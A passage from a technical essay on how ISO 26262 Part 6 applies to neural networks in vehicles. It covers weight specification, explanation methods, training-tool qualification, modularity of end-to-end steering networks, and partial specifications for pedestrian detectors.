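- The developer specifies the valid values, their intent and usage, their range and units, and the known dependencies between them (C.4.6).
- The developer verifies that the released data comply with this specification and that the software, with these data in place, provides its specified safety-related functions (C.4.9).
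- The software detects unintended changes to the data (C.4.10).
- The developer specifies the procedures and tools that generate the data, and the procedures for verifying them (C.4.11).

The matching distance is easy to specify. It is used to decide whether a radar cluster belongs to a known track, it is measured in metres, and an engineer can justify a range for it. Even the six weights in the example could be specified, by stating that the second unit measures how far x1 exceeds x2 and that the output must subtract that amount. A check against this rule would catch the changed weight.

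Unintended changes to the weights can be detected in a network of any size. In the usual floating-point format, 1 and −1 differ in a single bit, so one memory fault in the vehicle could turn the correct network into the wrong one. Table C.1 lists plausibility checks, redundant storage and error detecting codes against such faults, all marked ++ at ASIL D. An error detecting code computed over a hundred million weights detects a flipped bit as reliably as one computed over six. It can't detect a wrong weight produced by training, because the developer computes the code from that weight, and the check passes as long as the stored weights don't change.

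The specification becomes unworkable as networks grow. A million weights form about 500 billion pairs, and the two weights in any pair may depend on each other. Even a single weight may have no value that is valid independently of the others. In the example, doubling both weights that feed the second unit and halving the one that leaves it gives the same function, because doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output. The correct value of the last weight is therefore −0.5 in one version of the network and −1 in the other.

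Annex C can also be read more generously. It refers to the calibration data without expressly requiring an intent for each number, and it asks only for known dependencies. A developer might therefore specify the weights as one set, intended to detect pedestrians, with checks on their count, format and range. That may formally satisfy C.4.6, but the developer would still have nearly all the work to do under the second half of C.4.9, which requires showing that the software with these weights meets its specification. A note allows this verification at system level, so the annex doesn't rule out a network, but it gives no method for the verification.

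ISO seems to be taking this route. In January 2024, early in the drafting, the testing and certification company UL forecast in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* that the third edition would extend Annex C to the configuration of machine learning and include guidelines for handling training data. UL expected publication in 2027. These details may have changed since.

### Explanations in place of reading the weights

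If reviewers can't read a network's weights, they might instead examine an explanation of what the weights do. Salay and Czarnecki divide explanation methods into those that describe a whole model and those that explain a single output. A whole-model method might extract a decision tree that approximates the network. Reviewers can inspect the tree, but it may differ from the network in the cases where the network is wrong.

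LIME, which they cite for single outputs, makes many small changes to one input and fits a weighted sum to the resulting outputs. The size of each coefficient shows how much that part of the input mattered. For an image, the result can be a map of the regions that mattered most. On the two-unit network at x1 = 0.75 and x2 = 0.25, such a method gives 0 for x1 and 2 for x2, since the output there is twice x2. With the changed weight, it gives 2 for x1 and 0 for x2. A reviewer who knows that x2 should dominate would see the fault immediately, although no coding rule had detected it.

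The two versions agree wherever x1 is not larger than x2, and at x1 = 0.25 and x2 = 0.75 the method gives 1 and 1 for both. A local explanation is evidence about one region of the input, so the reviewer has to pick the right region and also know what the answer should depend on. A reviewer can plausibly judge this for a pedestrian detector if the map highlights the sky, but much less so if it highlights the pedestrian's legs, since the network may be responding to the legs or to the kerb beside them.

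Salay and Czarnecki turn such checks into requirements. An analysis must show that every feature the model uses is causally related to its output. For example, a pedestrian detector must not rely on the average brightness of an image, however well it correlates with pedestrians in the data. Reviewers must also establish why a test passed or failed, because a pass for the wrong reason is a form of unintended functionality. Salay and Czarnecki accept for this purpose only explanations that describe the model's actual computation. Some systems instead learn to produce the sentence a person might give as a reason. These sentences are easier to follow, but they cannot support assurance because they need not match what the network computed.

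Their survey of the research ends in 2018. A newer approach uses sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct the activity inside the original network as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Researchers first used them mainly on language models and later on image networks, where some features respond to things a person can name, such as a wheel or a kind of texture. This is closer to inspection than a heat map is, since reviewers can look at parts of the network and ask whether each belongs there. But the reconstruction is inexact and leaves some activity unexplained, and two autoencoders trained on the same network can yield different features. A named feature that should not be there is good evidence of a fault, but Part 6 requires confidence that faults are absent, and a list of sensible features is only weak evidence of that.

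The easiest remedy may be a simpler model. Salay and Czarnecki would require developers to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and to justify in the safety case any less interpretable choice. This would rule out a deep network for a task with two inputs. It would help less with camera images, where deep networks have been the most accurate option.

### Reviewing the data and the training code

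A footnote to Table 7 of Part 6 lets developers who generate code from a drawn model apply walk-through, pair programming and inspection to the model instead of to the code, if evidence justifies confidence in the code generator. Borg and colleagues cite this partial exemption for model-based development when they argue that some requirements cannot apply to learned units. By analogy, reviewers would inspect the training data, the network design and the training code instead of the weights.

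Another note in Part 6 allows checks on the model to replace checks on the source code only if code generation preserves the properties being checked. Training does not guarantee that the properties of the data carry over to the network, which may still be wrong on inputs between correct examples. Reviewing the data can therefore remove causes of failure, but it cannot show that the network is correct.

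Suppose that x1 is no larger than x2 in every training example of the two-unit network. The second unit then always outputs 0. The slope of the loss with respect to the last weight is twice the error times that output, so it is also 0, and training leaves the weight at its random starting value. The network fits every example perfectly whether that weight is −1 or 1. A reviewer who plots the examples would see that half of the input square is empty.

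Gaps in real data sets are harder to see. KITTI is a popular collection of road scenes for training and comparing object detectors. Radlak and colleagues suggest that missing labels and a poor split between its training and test data may explain some of the limits of published algorithms. They also cite a catalogue of 1,470 hazards that could affect computer vision, which reviewers could use as a checklist for what the data should contain. Salay and Czarnecki propose that the team verify the data set against written requirements and analyse its uncertainty.

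All this assumes that the reviewer has the data. Carmakers often buy perception components, and a supplier may deliver only the finished network. *DL-SPICE* (Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay, 2023), a set of guidelines from a joint research body of Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, recommends that suppliers also provide verification results and details of the data sets and architecture.

Training code is an ordinary program, so inspection and static analysis work on it as they do on inference code. Inspection matters most where an error would also corrupt the tests. If the routine that loads the examples swaps x1 and x2, the network learns the intended function with its inputs exchanged. The test examples pass through the same routine, so the measured error is zero. In the car the inputs arrive in the right order, and at x1 = 0.75 and x2 = 0.25 the output is 1 instead of 0.5. Annex B of Part 6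 warns that when code is generated from a model, tests derived from the same model cannot be the only check on both, and this warning also fits the loading error.

A review of the training procedure also has to cover more than the code. Salay and Czarnecki list four things to assess: differences between the training and operating environments, such as a camera mounted at another angle; changes in the world after training; whether the procedure keeps the network from fitting accidental details of the examples; and whether the loss reflects safety. A squared-error loss, for instance, penalizes a missed pedestrian and a false alarm equally.

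### Confidence in the training tools

Li and colleagues call for standard training libraries and platforms that are proven in practice, observing that developers typically use open-source ones. Clause 11 of ISO 26262 Part 8 has rules for such tools, and C.4.11 also points to these rules if the weights count as calibration data.

As described earlier, the confidence a tool needs depends on the errors it could introduce or miss and on whether anyone would notice. The answers set the tool confidence level, from TCL1, which needs no qualification, to TCL3. A training process involves at least three tools that come out differently:

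| Tool | Possible result of a malfunction | Chance of noticing it | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training framework | Worse weights | Good for gross faults, poor for small ones | TCL2 or TCL3 |
| Program that measures the error rate | A bad network looks good | Poor, unless a second program repeats the measurement | TCL3 |
| Converter that prepares the weights for the vehicle's processor | The network in the car differs from the tested one | Good, by running both versions on the same inputs | TCL1 |

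The levels are judgements that an assessor could dispute. The framework is difficult to judge because nobody knows what the right weights would have been, so a slightly poor network may result from a faulty tool, too little data or an unlucky random initialisation.

For a tool above TCL1, Part 8 offers four ways to gain confidence: a record of successful use, an evaluation of the tool's development process, validation of the tool, and development under a safety standard. It highly recommends (++) the last two at ASIL D. Open-source frameworks aren't usually developed under a safety standard, so validation is usually the remaining option of the two. The team can validate a framework by running it on problems with known answers, such as the training step in the first section. Starting from a last weight of −0.9, with the other weights held fixed, the framework must arrive at −0.925. Salay and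 Czarnecki ask developers to at least verify their machine learning tools against documented requirements, and ideally to qualify them.

Such tests can cover individual operations but not a full training run, which has no known answer to check against. A network that performs well on sound tests is no worse for having come from a faulty training run, so this gap matters less than it seems. A faulty measuring program, however, would hide the failures of any network. If time for qualification is short, the program that measures the error rate and the routine that loads its data should be qualified first.

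## Modularity and limited complexity: networks that steer from camera images

Table 3 of Part 6 lists nine principles for dividing software into components and units, whereas coding rules apply within a unit. ISO highly recommends all nine at ASIL D.

| Principle in Table 3 | Marked ++ from | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical structure of components | ASIL A | People can understand the software one level at a time |
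| Restricted size and complexity of components | ASIL A | One person can grasp and test a component |
| Restricted size of interfaces | ASIL D | Few values pass between components, so engineers can specify each |
| Strong cohesion within a component | ASIL B | Each component has one job to test it against |
| Loose coupling between components | ASIL B | A change in one component leaves the others valid |
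| Appropriate scheduling | ASIL A | Every task finishes on time |
| Restricted use of interrupts | ASIL D | The order of execution stays predictable |
| Spatial isolation of components | ASIL D | A fault in one component cannot overwrite another's memory |
| Management of shared resources | ASIL A | Components do not get in each other's way |

ISO 26262 Part 6 sets no numerical limits. A footnote defines "restricted" as minimized in balance with other design considerations, so companies choose their own thresholds. *Planning Software Architecture and Modeling Patterns for ISO 26262 Compliance*, a MathWorks guide by Groß, Moore and Lee, gives two thresholds that MathWorks agreed on with several carmakers and suppliers, a cyclomatic complexity of 30 or lower and fewer than 500 model elements.

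Dividing software into components also lets engineers prove something about the whole from facts about the parts. Suppose a lane-keeping function has a lane detector that reports the centre of the lane to within 0.2 metres, a planner that draws a path within 0.1 metres of the reported centre, and a controller that keeps the car within 0.3 metres of the path. In the worst case these errors add up, so the car stays within 0.6 metres of the true centre. Testers can check each bound separately. If a supplier delivers a new detector that is accurate only to 0.25 metres, the team repeats the detector's tests and updates the sum.

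### A network from pixels to steering

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an experimental network at the chip maker NVIDIA that has no such components. It is end-to-end, meaning that a single network maps sensor data directly to a driving command. The researchers wanted to avoid having to recognise human-chosen features, such as lane markings and guard rails, and write if-then rules about them.

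The training data came from about 72 hours of driving. Each example paired a camera image with the human driver's steering command, expressed as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres and a value of zero means straight ahead. Training minimized the mean squared difference between the network's command and the driver's.

The network has nine layers: one that normalizes the image, five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights across the image, using the same weights at every position. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes every value from the previous layer as input. The weight counts below are calculated from the layer sizes and include one added constant per feature map or unit.

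| Layer | Output values | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized camera image | 3 × 66 × 200 | none trained |
| Convolution, 5 × 5 window | 24 × 31 × 98 | 1,824 |
| Convolution, 5 × 5 window | 36 × 14 × 47 | 21,636 |
| Convolution, 5 × 5 window | 48 × 5 × 22 | 43,248 |
| Convolution, 3 × 3 window | 64 × 3 × 20 | 27,712 |
| Convolution, 3 × 3 window | 64 × 1 × 18 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected | 100 | 115,300 |
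| Fully connected | 50 | 5,050 |
| Fully connected | 10 | 510 |
| Steering command | 1 | 11 |
| Total | | 252,219 |

Bojarski and colleagues round this to 250 thousand parameters. They also count about 27 million connections, more than the number of parameters because a convolutional layer uses each weight many times. The first convolutional layer applies its 1,824 weights at 3,038 positions, which makes about 5.5 million connections.

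They tested the network first in a simulator that replayed about three hours of recorded driving and shifted the images to match the network's own steering. Whenever the simulated car was more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. The score assumes that a real intervention would take six seconds:

autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 s / elapsed time) × 100%

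On the road, the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It drove 10 miles of a motorway with no takeovers. If takeovers on the road also lasted six seconds, 98% corresponds to one takeover every five minutes.

In the three-component lane keeper, engineers could look at each of those takeovers and see whether the detector, the planner or the controller had broken its bound. With a network that steers directly from camera images, they have only the image and the wrong steering value. Bojarski and colleagues themselves ask for better methods to verify the network's robustness.

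### The principles applied

A team would probably rate a wrong steering command at motorway speed ASIL D, so all nine principles carry the strongest mark. Applying them gives different results for the inference code and for the function that the weights encode.

| Principle | Inference code | Learned function |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | One component among others in the car | No level between the whole network and single weighted sums |
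| Size and complexity | A few short loops | About 252,000 weights |
| Small interfaces | 39,600 pixel values in, one number out | 1,152 unnamed values pass from the last convolution to the first fully connected layer |
| Cohesion | Computes the network and nothing else | Finding the road, choosing a path and steering all share the same weights |
| Loose coupling | Depends only on the image and the weights | Each layer depends on everything before it |
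| Scheduling | The same number of operations for every image | No separate question |
| Interrupts | Needs none | No separate question |
| Spatial isolation | Weights and working memory can have their own protected area | No separate question |
| Shared resources | Needs managed access to the processor | No separate question |

The inference code does well on these principles, and it may do better than much ordinary software on scheduling, because a network of this kind runs the same operations for every image. The learned function fails the first five principles, except that its external interface has few outputs.

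This failure is harder to repair than the failure of the coding rules, which other methods can make up for. The requirement above Table 3 is that the architectural design be modular, encapsulated, simple and comprehensible, among other characteristics, so modularity is itself a goal. A developer can argue that the requirement applies to the car's software as a whole, in which the network is only one component. That argument is reasonable for a network that recognises traffic signs but weak for one that does nearly all the driving.

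ISO also lists an excessive number of requirements allocated to a single design element as a sign of high complexity. In an end-to-end system, almost every requirement on the driving function falls on the same element. Bojarski and colleagues had at least one precise requirement, that the car return to the desired position and direction in two seconds. They added shifted and rotated images to the training data and labelled each with a command that would do this. In ordinary software, an engineer would allocate this requirement to a controller and test the controller against it, but in the steering network it exists only in the labels.

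### The Waterloo case against end-to-end use

Salay and colleagues reject the argument that the network's layers count as its parts. Before training, the layers are the same whatever the network is for, so they see them as a generic execution layer that runs whatever function the network learns. Bojarski and colleagues designed the convolutional layers to extract features and the fully connected layers to act as a controller, but they note that training the system end to end leaves no clean break between the two. NVIDIA's follow-up paper, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), repeats the point.

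Studying a trained network might still reveal parts with distinct functions. Bojarski and colleagues saw the outline of an unpaved road in the first two convolutional layers of their network, although they had never trained it to detect road outlines. For a picture of a forest, they saw mostly noise. Salay and colleagues argue that any such structure emerges in training and is unstable, since retraining on a slightly different data set can change it arbitrarily. They conclude that a neural network has no software units that developers can build independently of the architecture.

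They add that end-to-end training can, in some cases, require exponentially more data than a programmed architecture. Suppose driving depends on three factors with ten variants each. Three separate components need examples of 30 variants in total, while a single network may need examples of all 1,000 combinations. The steering network learned from 72 hours of driving data, but it only had to follow a lane, and its developers discarded all recordings of lane changes and turns.

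For these reasons, Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end use. Salay and Czarnecki left end-to-end use out of their 2018 assessment. They covered only the methods for detecting and handling errors from the clause on architecture, so their scores do not cover Table 3.

### What retraining changes

Salay and colleagues support the claim of instability by arguing that training from different random starts can produce many different networks, and that two of these may differ greatly in structure even if they behave alike. They cite no retraining experiment for this claim.

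The two-unit network from the first section shows that such an outcome is possible. It computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 − h2. Here is another network of the same shape:

h1 = ReLU(2 × x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 − h2

For inputs between 0 and 1, both networks give the same output. At x1 = 0.75 and x2 = 0.25, the second network computes 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, as the first one does. But h2 measures how far x1 exceeds x2 in the first network and how far x2 exceeds x1 in the second. A reviewer who documented h2 after one training run could find its meaning reversed after the next, and the test results would not reveal the change.

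Retraining a large network probably does not change its layers arbitrarily. Image classifiers trained from different starting weights regularly develop similar detectors for edges and colours in their early layers, though individual units in later layers match less well. Whether this holds for steering networks is an open question. Even if it does, the similarity would not help an assessor much, because a software unit has a fixed identity and specification, and a later layer that only roughly matches its version before retraining has neither.

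The instability also matters only when someone retrains the network, so evidence about one release stays valid for that release. Updates take more work than in ordinary software, where the team repeats only the tests of the changed component and of its connections to others. After retraining an end-to-end network, the team has to repeat all the tests and redo any analysis of the network's internals from scratch.

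### Giving intermediate values a fixed meaning

Developers can reduce the problem by training the network to produce intermediate results that people have defined. ST-P3, a 2022 research system described in Li's (2024) tutorial, adds perception and prediction tasks to an end-to-end network and plans a path by minimizing a cost. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) splits the last stage of its network into one part that proposes several paths and another that scores them, with human-readable sub-scores for qualities such as safety and efficiency.

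With this kind of training, the intermediate result keeps its meaning when the network is retrained. For example, the same output lists the detected cars in every version of the network, so testers can compare it with the cars' true positions. How much this comparison adds to the safety argument depends on where the result appears in the network.

In the lane keeper example, the network might estimate the lane centre to within 0.2 metres. If the steering part receives only this estimate, the bounds add up as before, and the network has two real modules. If the steering part also reads a few hundred unnamed values from earlier layers, the estimate is a side output. It can then be correct while the car steers off the road, because the steering part doesn't have to use it. A side output helps engineers find faults, but it doesn't give a bound on the steering.

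Requiring a network to steer from intermediate outputs can limit how well it drives. Bojarski and colleagues argue that people choose intermediate criteria such as lane detection because they are easy to interpret, which doesn't guarantee the best performance of the whole system. A steering module that receives only a list of cars also can't respond to anything the list has no field for, such as a driver who is looking at a phone.

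Training the parts separately is another way to keep them apart. The team trains a detector, freezes it, tests it against its own requirements and then trains the planner on its outputs. Later changes to the planner then do not change the detector. Joint training also adjusts the detector's weights to reduce errors in the final path, so every improvement to the planner may alter the detector. A compromise would be to train both jointly once and then freeze the detector.

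*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate encoder for each type of sensor, so that the system keeps working if one sensor degrades, and likens this to the independent subsystems of ISO 26262. The encoders feed one shared set of internal values. The paper reports no experiment and leaves it to future work to verify that the paths are independent. Its implementation makes this look doubtful, because it projects the laser scanner's measurements onto the camera image and passes the combination through a single image network. A fault in that network or in the camera's alignment would affect both paths.

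### Driving systems in 2025 and 2026

Several companies have moved towards the undivided design that Salay and colleagues advised against. In its safety report, NVIDIA uses the name AV 1.0 for the older approach, which has separate components for detection, prediction, planning and control, and AV 2.0 for the new one, in which one large model turns sensor data into a path for the car. NVIDIA lists avoiding overcomplicated pipelines as a benefit of the new approach, and it also advocates adding guardrails and uncertainty estimates to such models.

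Tesla makes the strongest case for not splitting the driving task. Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, argued in an October 2025 post that dividing the task into perception, prediction and planning makes a system cumbersome and limits it. He has also said that human values proved very hard to write down as code, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The trade news site Teslarati adds that Tesla has built tools to make its network interpretable and testable, including a simulator and a method that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions. A reconstructed scene is a side output in the sense above unless the steering depends on it, though these tools may well be useful to Tesla's engineers.

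The British company Wayve has a commercial reason for building one general model instead of a separate network for each application. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that separate networks would overload the company, and that it wants to spread the costs of one model over many carmakers.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes a middle way. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model's components pass each other learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes only from training. Training adjusts all components to reduce errors in the final output. The model also produces structured results, such as objects and elements of the road map. *ML at Waymo*, a slide deck by Tsui (2026), the company's head of machine learning platforms, shows a sensor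 encoder, a vision-language model and a decoder that outputs driving actions and predictions for other road users. In the slides, the encoder passes on both objects and embeddings.

Waymo's components have names and defined outputs, but they also pass on unnamed values alongside the named ones. By the lane-keeper test, checking the objects alone would not bound the driving actions. *Waymo AI*, Gravell's personal summary of the company's post, mentions a separate safety validator that checks the driving model's output in the car. Gravell presumes that the validator is not a learned component.

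Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, says in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best models still hallucinate. Both sides are talking about their rivals' products. In Waymo's favor, Tsui reports 82% to 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers in three categories, over more than 170 million miles. But those figures cover the whole service in the cities where it operates, so they don't show how much the architecture contributed.

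### What assessors can do with an undivided network

No certification body appears to have published criteria for accepting under Part 6 a single network that drives a car. NVIDIA runs an inspection lab that checks partners' systems, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited it for standards including ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. Accreditation establishes that the lab is competent to inspect, but not how an inspector should treat Table 3 when there is only one component. A lab owned by a supplier of such systems is also not the most natural place to decide that.

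*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), by researchers at the University of Warwick, divides the safety argument into parts instead of dividing the software. It uses Assurance 2.0, a method in which the safety case consists of claims, arguments, evidence and explicit counterarguments that the developer must answer. The framework breaks claims down in three tiers and borrows a checklist from factory quality control that covers people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment. The paper applies the framework to an end-to-end vehicle.

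This gives an assessor an order to work through, which is one purpose of a hierarchy, but it does not replace compositional proof. The network may still fail in rain even if the training data and the test routes both cover rain. In the lane keeper, by contrast, the three bounds together imply a fourth.

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) doubts that module-by-module approval will be enough, even for systems that are divided into modules. It expects the current method to reach its limits because of circular reasoning. The circularity is presumably that what the perception must notice depends on what the car plans to do, while the plan depends on what the perception has noticed. For example, a pedestrian behind the car matters only if the car is about to reverse. The paper still treats the modular method as a basis to extend, and it favours a hybrid in which learned components have data-based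 interface definitions.

### Principles around the network, measures inside it

Developers can apply Table 3 in full to everything that surrounds the network. The inference code can run in its own memory partition. This is also useful because clause 7.4.8 requires all of the embedded software to be treated at the highest ASIL of any component unless the components meet criteria for coexistence, which include freedom from interference.

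The output interface is also worth keeping small. Because the steering network outputs only 1/r, a few lines of ordinary code can limit it. Sideways acceleration in a curve is the speed squared times 1/r, so at 30 metres per second, a limit of 3 metres per second squared rules out curves with a radius below 300 metres. Engineers can specify and review this limiter and prove it correct by the usual methods. The limiter does not make the network safe, because a steady wrong command at the limit moves the car 1.5 metres sideways in one second, which is enough to leave many lanes.

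The complexity thresholds in common use do not work for networks. Groß and colleagues warn that a state chart, a diagram of a program's modes and the switches between them, can have very high cyclomatic complexity while counting as a single block. A network is the opposite case, with very simple code and a huge number of weights. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) calls end-to-end systems typically simpler because they consist of fewer components, which is true of the diagram and misleading about the function. Some other measures do carry information:

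| Measure | Two-unit network | Steering network | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6 | About 252,000 | How much the training data must determine |
| Internal units | 2 | About 107,000 | Ceiling on the number of distinct pieces in the function |
| Undecided units | 1 | Depends on the inputs considered | Effort of formal verification |
| Largest slope | 2 | Needs estimating | How far a small change of input can move the output |

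A unit is undecided if its weighted sum can be either positive or negative for the inputs considered. In the original two-unit network, the first sum is never negative, so ReLU never changes it. The second can have either sign, so the function consists of two flat pieces that meet where x1 equals x2. Each further undecided unit can double the number of pieces. If the steering network uses ReLU throughout, the upper limit on the number of pieces over all possible images is 2 to the power of about 107,000. Far fewer would occur in practice, and for tiny changes to a single image most units may be decided.

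Weight count is the easiest measure to obtain but probably the least useful for comparing designs. The first fully connected layer of the steering network holds almost half of the weights but accounts for less than 1% of the connections. The number of undecided units is more useful because a team can use it to determine in advance whether a proof about the network is feasible. If it is not, the team can choose a smaller network or a narrower set of inputs.

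## Stating requirements for a pedestrian detector that has no full specification

A proof about a network needs a property to prove, and a test needs a correct answer to compare with the output. In Part 6, both come from the specification, which must describe a software unit's behaviour in enough detail for developers to implement it (8.4.3 in the 2011 edition). The radar tracker's matching rule meets this requirement easily, but nobody can write such a description for Salay and Czarnecki's main example, a classifier that outputs yes if a camera image shows a pedestrian and no otherwise.

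### Why neither a definition nor a training set is enough

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the Merriam-Webster definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", which excludes someone in a wheelchair. The word "person" is closer to the intent, but it also includes the driver of the next car, whom the detector should not report. Each revision adds another term that needs a definition.

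Even a perfect definition of a pedestrian in words would not tell a program what to do with pixels. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) makes this point about stop signs. A rule would have to describe the position, shape and orientation of every possible sign in pixel values, and anyone who could write that rule could program the detector directly, without machine learning.

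A finite training set cannot replace the rule either, because it covers a vanishingly small share of possible images. NVIDIA's steering network takes 39,600 input values. If each has 256 levels, the number of possible images has more than 95,000 digits. Most of these images are noise that no camera would produce, but nobody can list the rest. Labels can also be wrong. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) shows an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that is labelled 7 although the paper's analysis of the network points to a 1.

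Salay and colleagues observe that the missing specification affects only some levels of the V-model. The requirement "identify pedestrians" is abstract but complete, and engineers can trace it to a hazard. They can also write careful requirements for the data. But nobody can specify how to get from pixels to the answer.

Because a pedestrian detector has no full specification, Salay and Czarnecki replace the usual software safety requirements with the strongest partial specification the developers can find and a specification of the data set. Reviewers must check that the two together cover the possible inputs adequately. The specifications and the review are needed only for outputs that can violate a safety requirement. If the braking function uses an object's position and ignores its class, the class label needs neither.

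### Conditions that every output must meet

A partial specification is a condition that every correct pair of input and output must meet but that does not fix the output completely. In its general form it joins a precondition on the input to a postcondition on the pair. For a network F and every input I:

pre(I) ⇒ post(I, F(I))

The arrow means "implies". A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one must allow at least one and may allow several.

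For a classifier that answers yes or no, the condition C can take two special forms:

- C is sufficient if C(I) ⇒ F(I) = yes.
- C is necessary if F(I) = yes ⇒ C(I).

Other conditions compare the outputs for two related inputs. An invariant requires the output to stay the same after a change g to the input, F(g(I)) = F(I). An equivariant requires the output to change to match, F(g(I)) = g'(F(I)). The table gives an example of each type for a pedestrian detector, most of them from Salay and Czarnecki.

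| Type | Example | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre- and postcondition | If the exposure is normal, every reported box lies inside the image | Yes |
| Necessary condition | A pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall | Yes, if a sensor measures the distance |
| Sufficient condition | An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a pedestrian | No, because a program would first have to find the parts |
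| Invariant | Moving the picture one pixel to the right does not change the answer | Yes, by running both images |
| Equivariant | Mirroring the picture mirrors the reported boxes | Yes, by running both images |
| Probabilistic constraint | The heights of detected pedestrians follow a known distribution | Only for a large set of detections |
| Context constraint | A pedestrian is near the road and not in a shop window | The distance yes, with a map; the shop window no |

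To check the height, a program multiplies the object's size in pixels by its distance and divides by the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object that fills 150 pixels at 20 metres is 3 metres tall, so it is not a pedestrian.

The height condition can only reject detections. It removes some false alarms, and so some needless braking, but it never finds a pedestrian the network missed. A sufficient condition would, because the detector must report a pedestrian whenever the condition holds, but no program can check such a condition here. The conditions that are easy to check for a detector therefore mostly guard against false alarms, which are less deadly than missed pedestrians.

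The height limit is also open to dispute. The Waterloo researchers gave it as 9 feet in 2017 and 8 feet in 2018, when they claimed only that the condition holds with high likelihood. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall.

Invariants need preconditions. The rule that moving the picture must not change the answer makes sense only while the pedestrian stays inside the frame. Without that limit, repeated moves, with black pixels filling the gap on the left, would eventually turn any picture black, so the classifier would have to give every picture the answer it gives to a black one. A tester can ensure that the pedestrian stays inside the frame only for images in which someone has marked the pedestrian.

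A probabilistic constraint applies to a set of outputs. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) gives calibration as an example. Among all detections that the network reports with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. If a team examines 1,000 such detections and finds only 760 correct, the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviation is about 13. But a detector can pass this check even if most of its errors involve children.

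### The grounding problem

Salay and Czarnecki write their sufficient condition as a logical formula, in which ∧ means "and":

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ there are l, l', t, a, a', h in I with Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l') ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a') ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l', t, a, a') ∧ l ≠ l' ∧ a ≠ a'

To apply this formula to an array of pixels, a program must first decide which pixels form a leg. "Leg" is as hard to define as "pedestrian", since legs may be in trousers, under a long coat or behind a parked car. The formula therefore defines one concept that nobody can specify in terms of four others, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. Writing a requirement in logic does not prevent ordinary mistakes either. The printed formula does not connect the head to the body or mention standing, although the version in words requires both.

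They suggest a specification language closer to images. A deformable part model describes a body as a set of parts that can shift relative to each other within limits, like a jointed wire frame. A program can test whether an image fits the model, and a person can inspect the model to judge what it covers. But developers still train part of it from examples, so it shrinks the ungrounded pieces without removing them.

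Xie and colleagues fill the gap with a second network. They train a network g only to recognise stop signs and then require of the driving network f:

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

Existing proof tools can handle this property because it contains only networks and numbers. The researchers advise training g on different data from f and preferably giving it a different design. They suggest that regulators or testing companies such as TÜV could supply such networks. They tried the method on German traffic signs and handwritten digits, not on a driving system.

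For pedestrians, the property would be only as good as g, because a proof shows that f reports a pedestrian wherever g does. If both networks miss a child in a dark coat, the "if" part is false and the property holds. If g reports a pedestrian in an image of pure noise and f does not, the proof fails over a case that will never occur on a road. Such a proof could be useful if a testing company had examined g far more thoroughly than any carmaker examines f, but then the company would need a specification for g.

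### Properties that need no definition of a pedestrian

A property avoids the grounding problem if it refers only to the network's numerical inputs and outputs. The simplest example is an output range, but the range has to exclude something. *AutoSpec* (2024) points out that any network satisfies an infinite range. Requiring a confidence between 0 and 1 is hardly better, because the last operation in most detectors guarantees it.

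Monotonicity requires the output to move in only one direction as an input rises. To set such a requirement, the developer must know what a rise in that input means. More light on a single pixel is no reason to believe or doubt that a pedestrian is there, so monotonicity is not a useful requirement for camera images.

Local robustness does apply to images. For one given image x and a small distance ε, it requires:

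if |x'ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then F(x') = F(x)

The formula has no term for a pedestrian, and a program can search for violations or try to prove that none exist.

The robustness requirement also doesn't check whether the answer is correct. Suppose the two-unit network from the first section drives a decision that is yes when y is above 0.6. At x1 = 0.75 and x2 = 0.25, the correct network gives 0.5, so the answer is no, and it stays no as long as neither input moves by more than 0.05. The faulty version, whose last weight is 1, gives 1.5, so it wrongly answers yes, and its answer stays the same as long as both inputs move by less than 0.45. By this measure, the faulty network is nine times as robust as the correct one, and a detector that always answers no is perfectly robust. Developers can exclude such cases by requiring the correct label instead of F(x), but then they need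 a label for each image.

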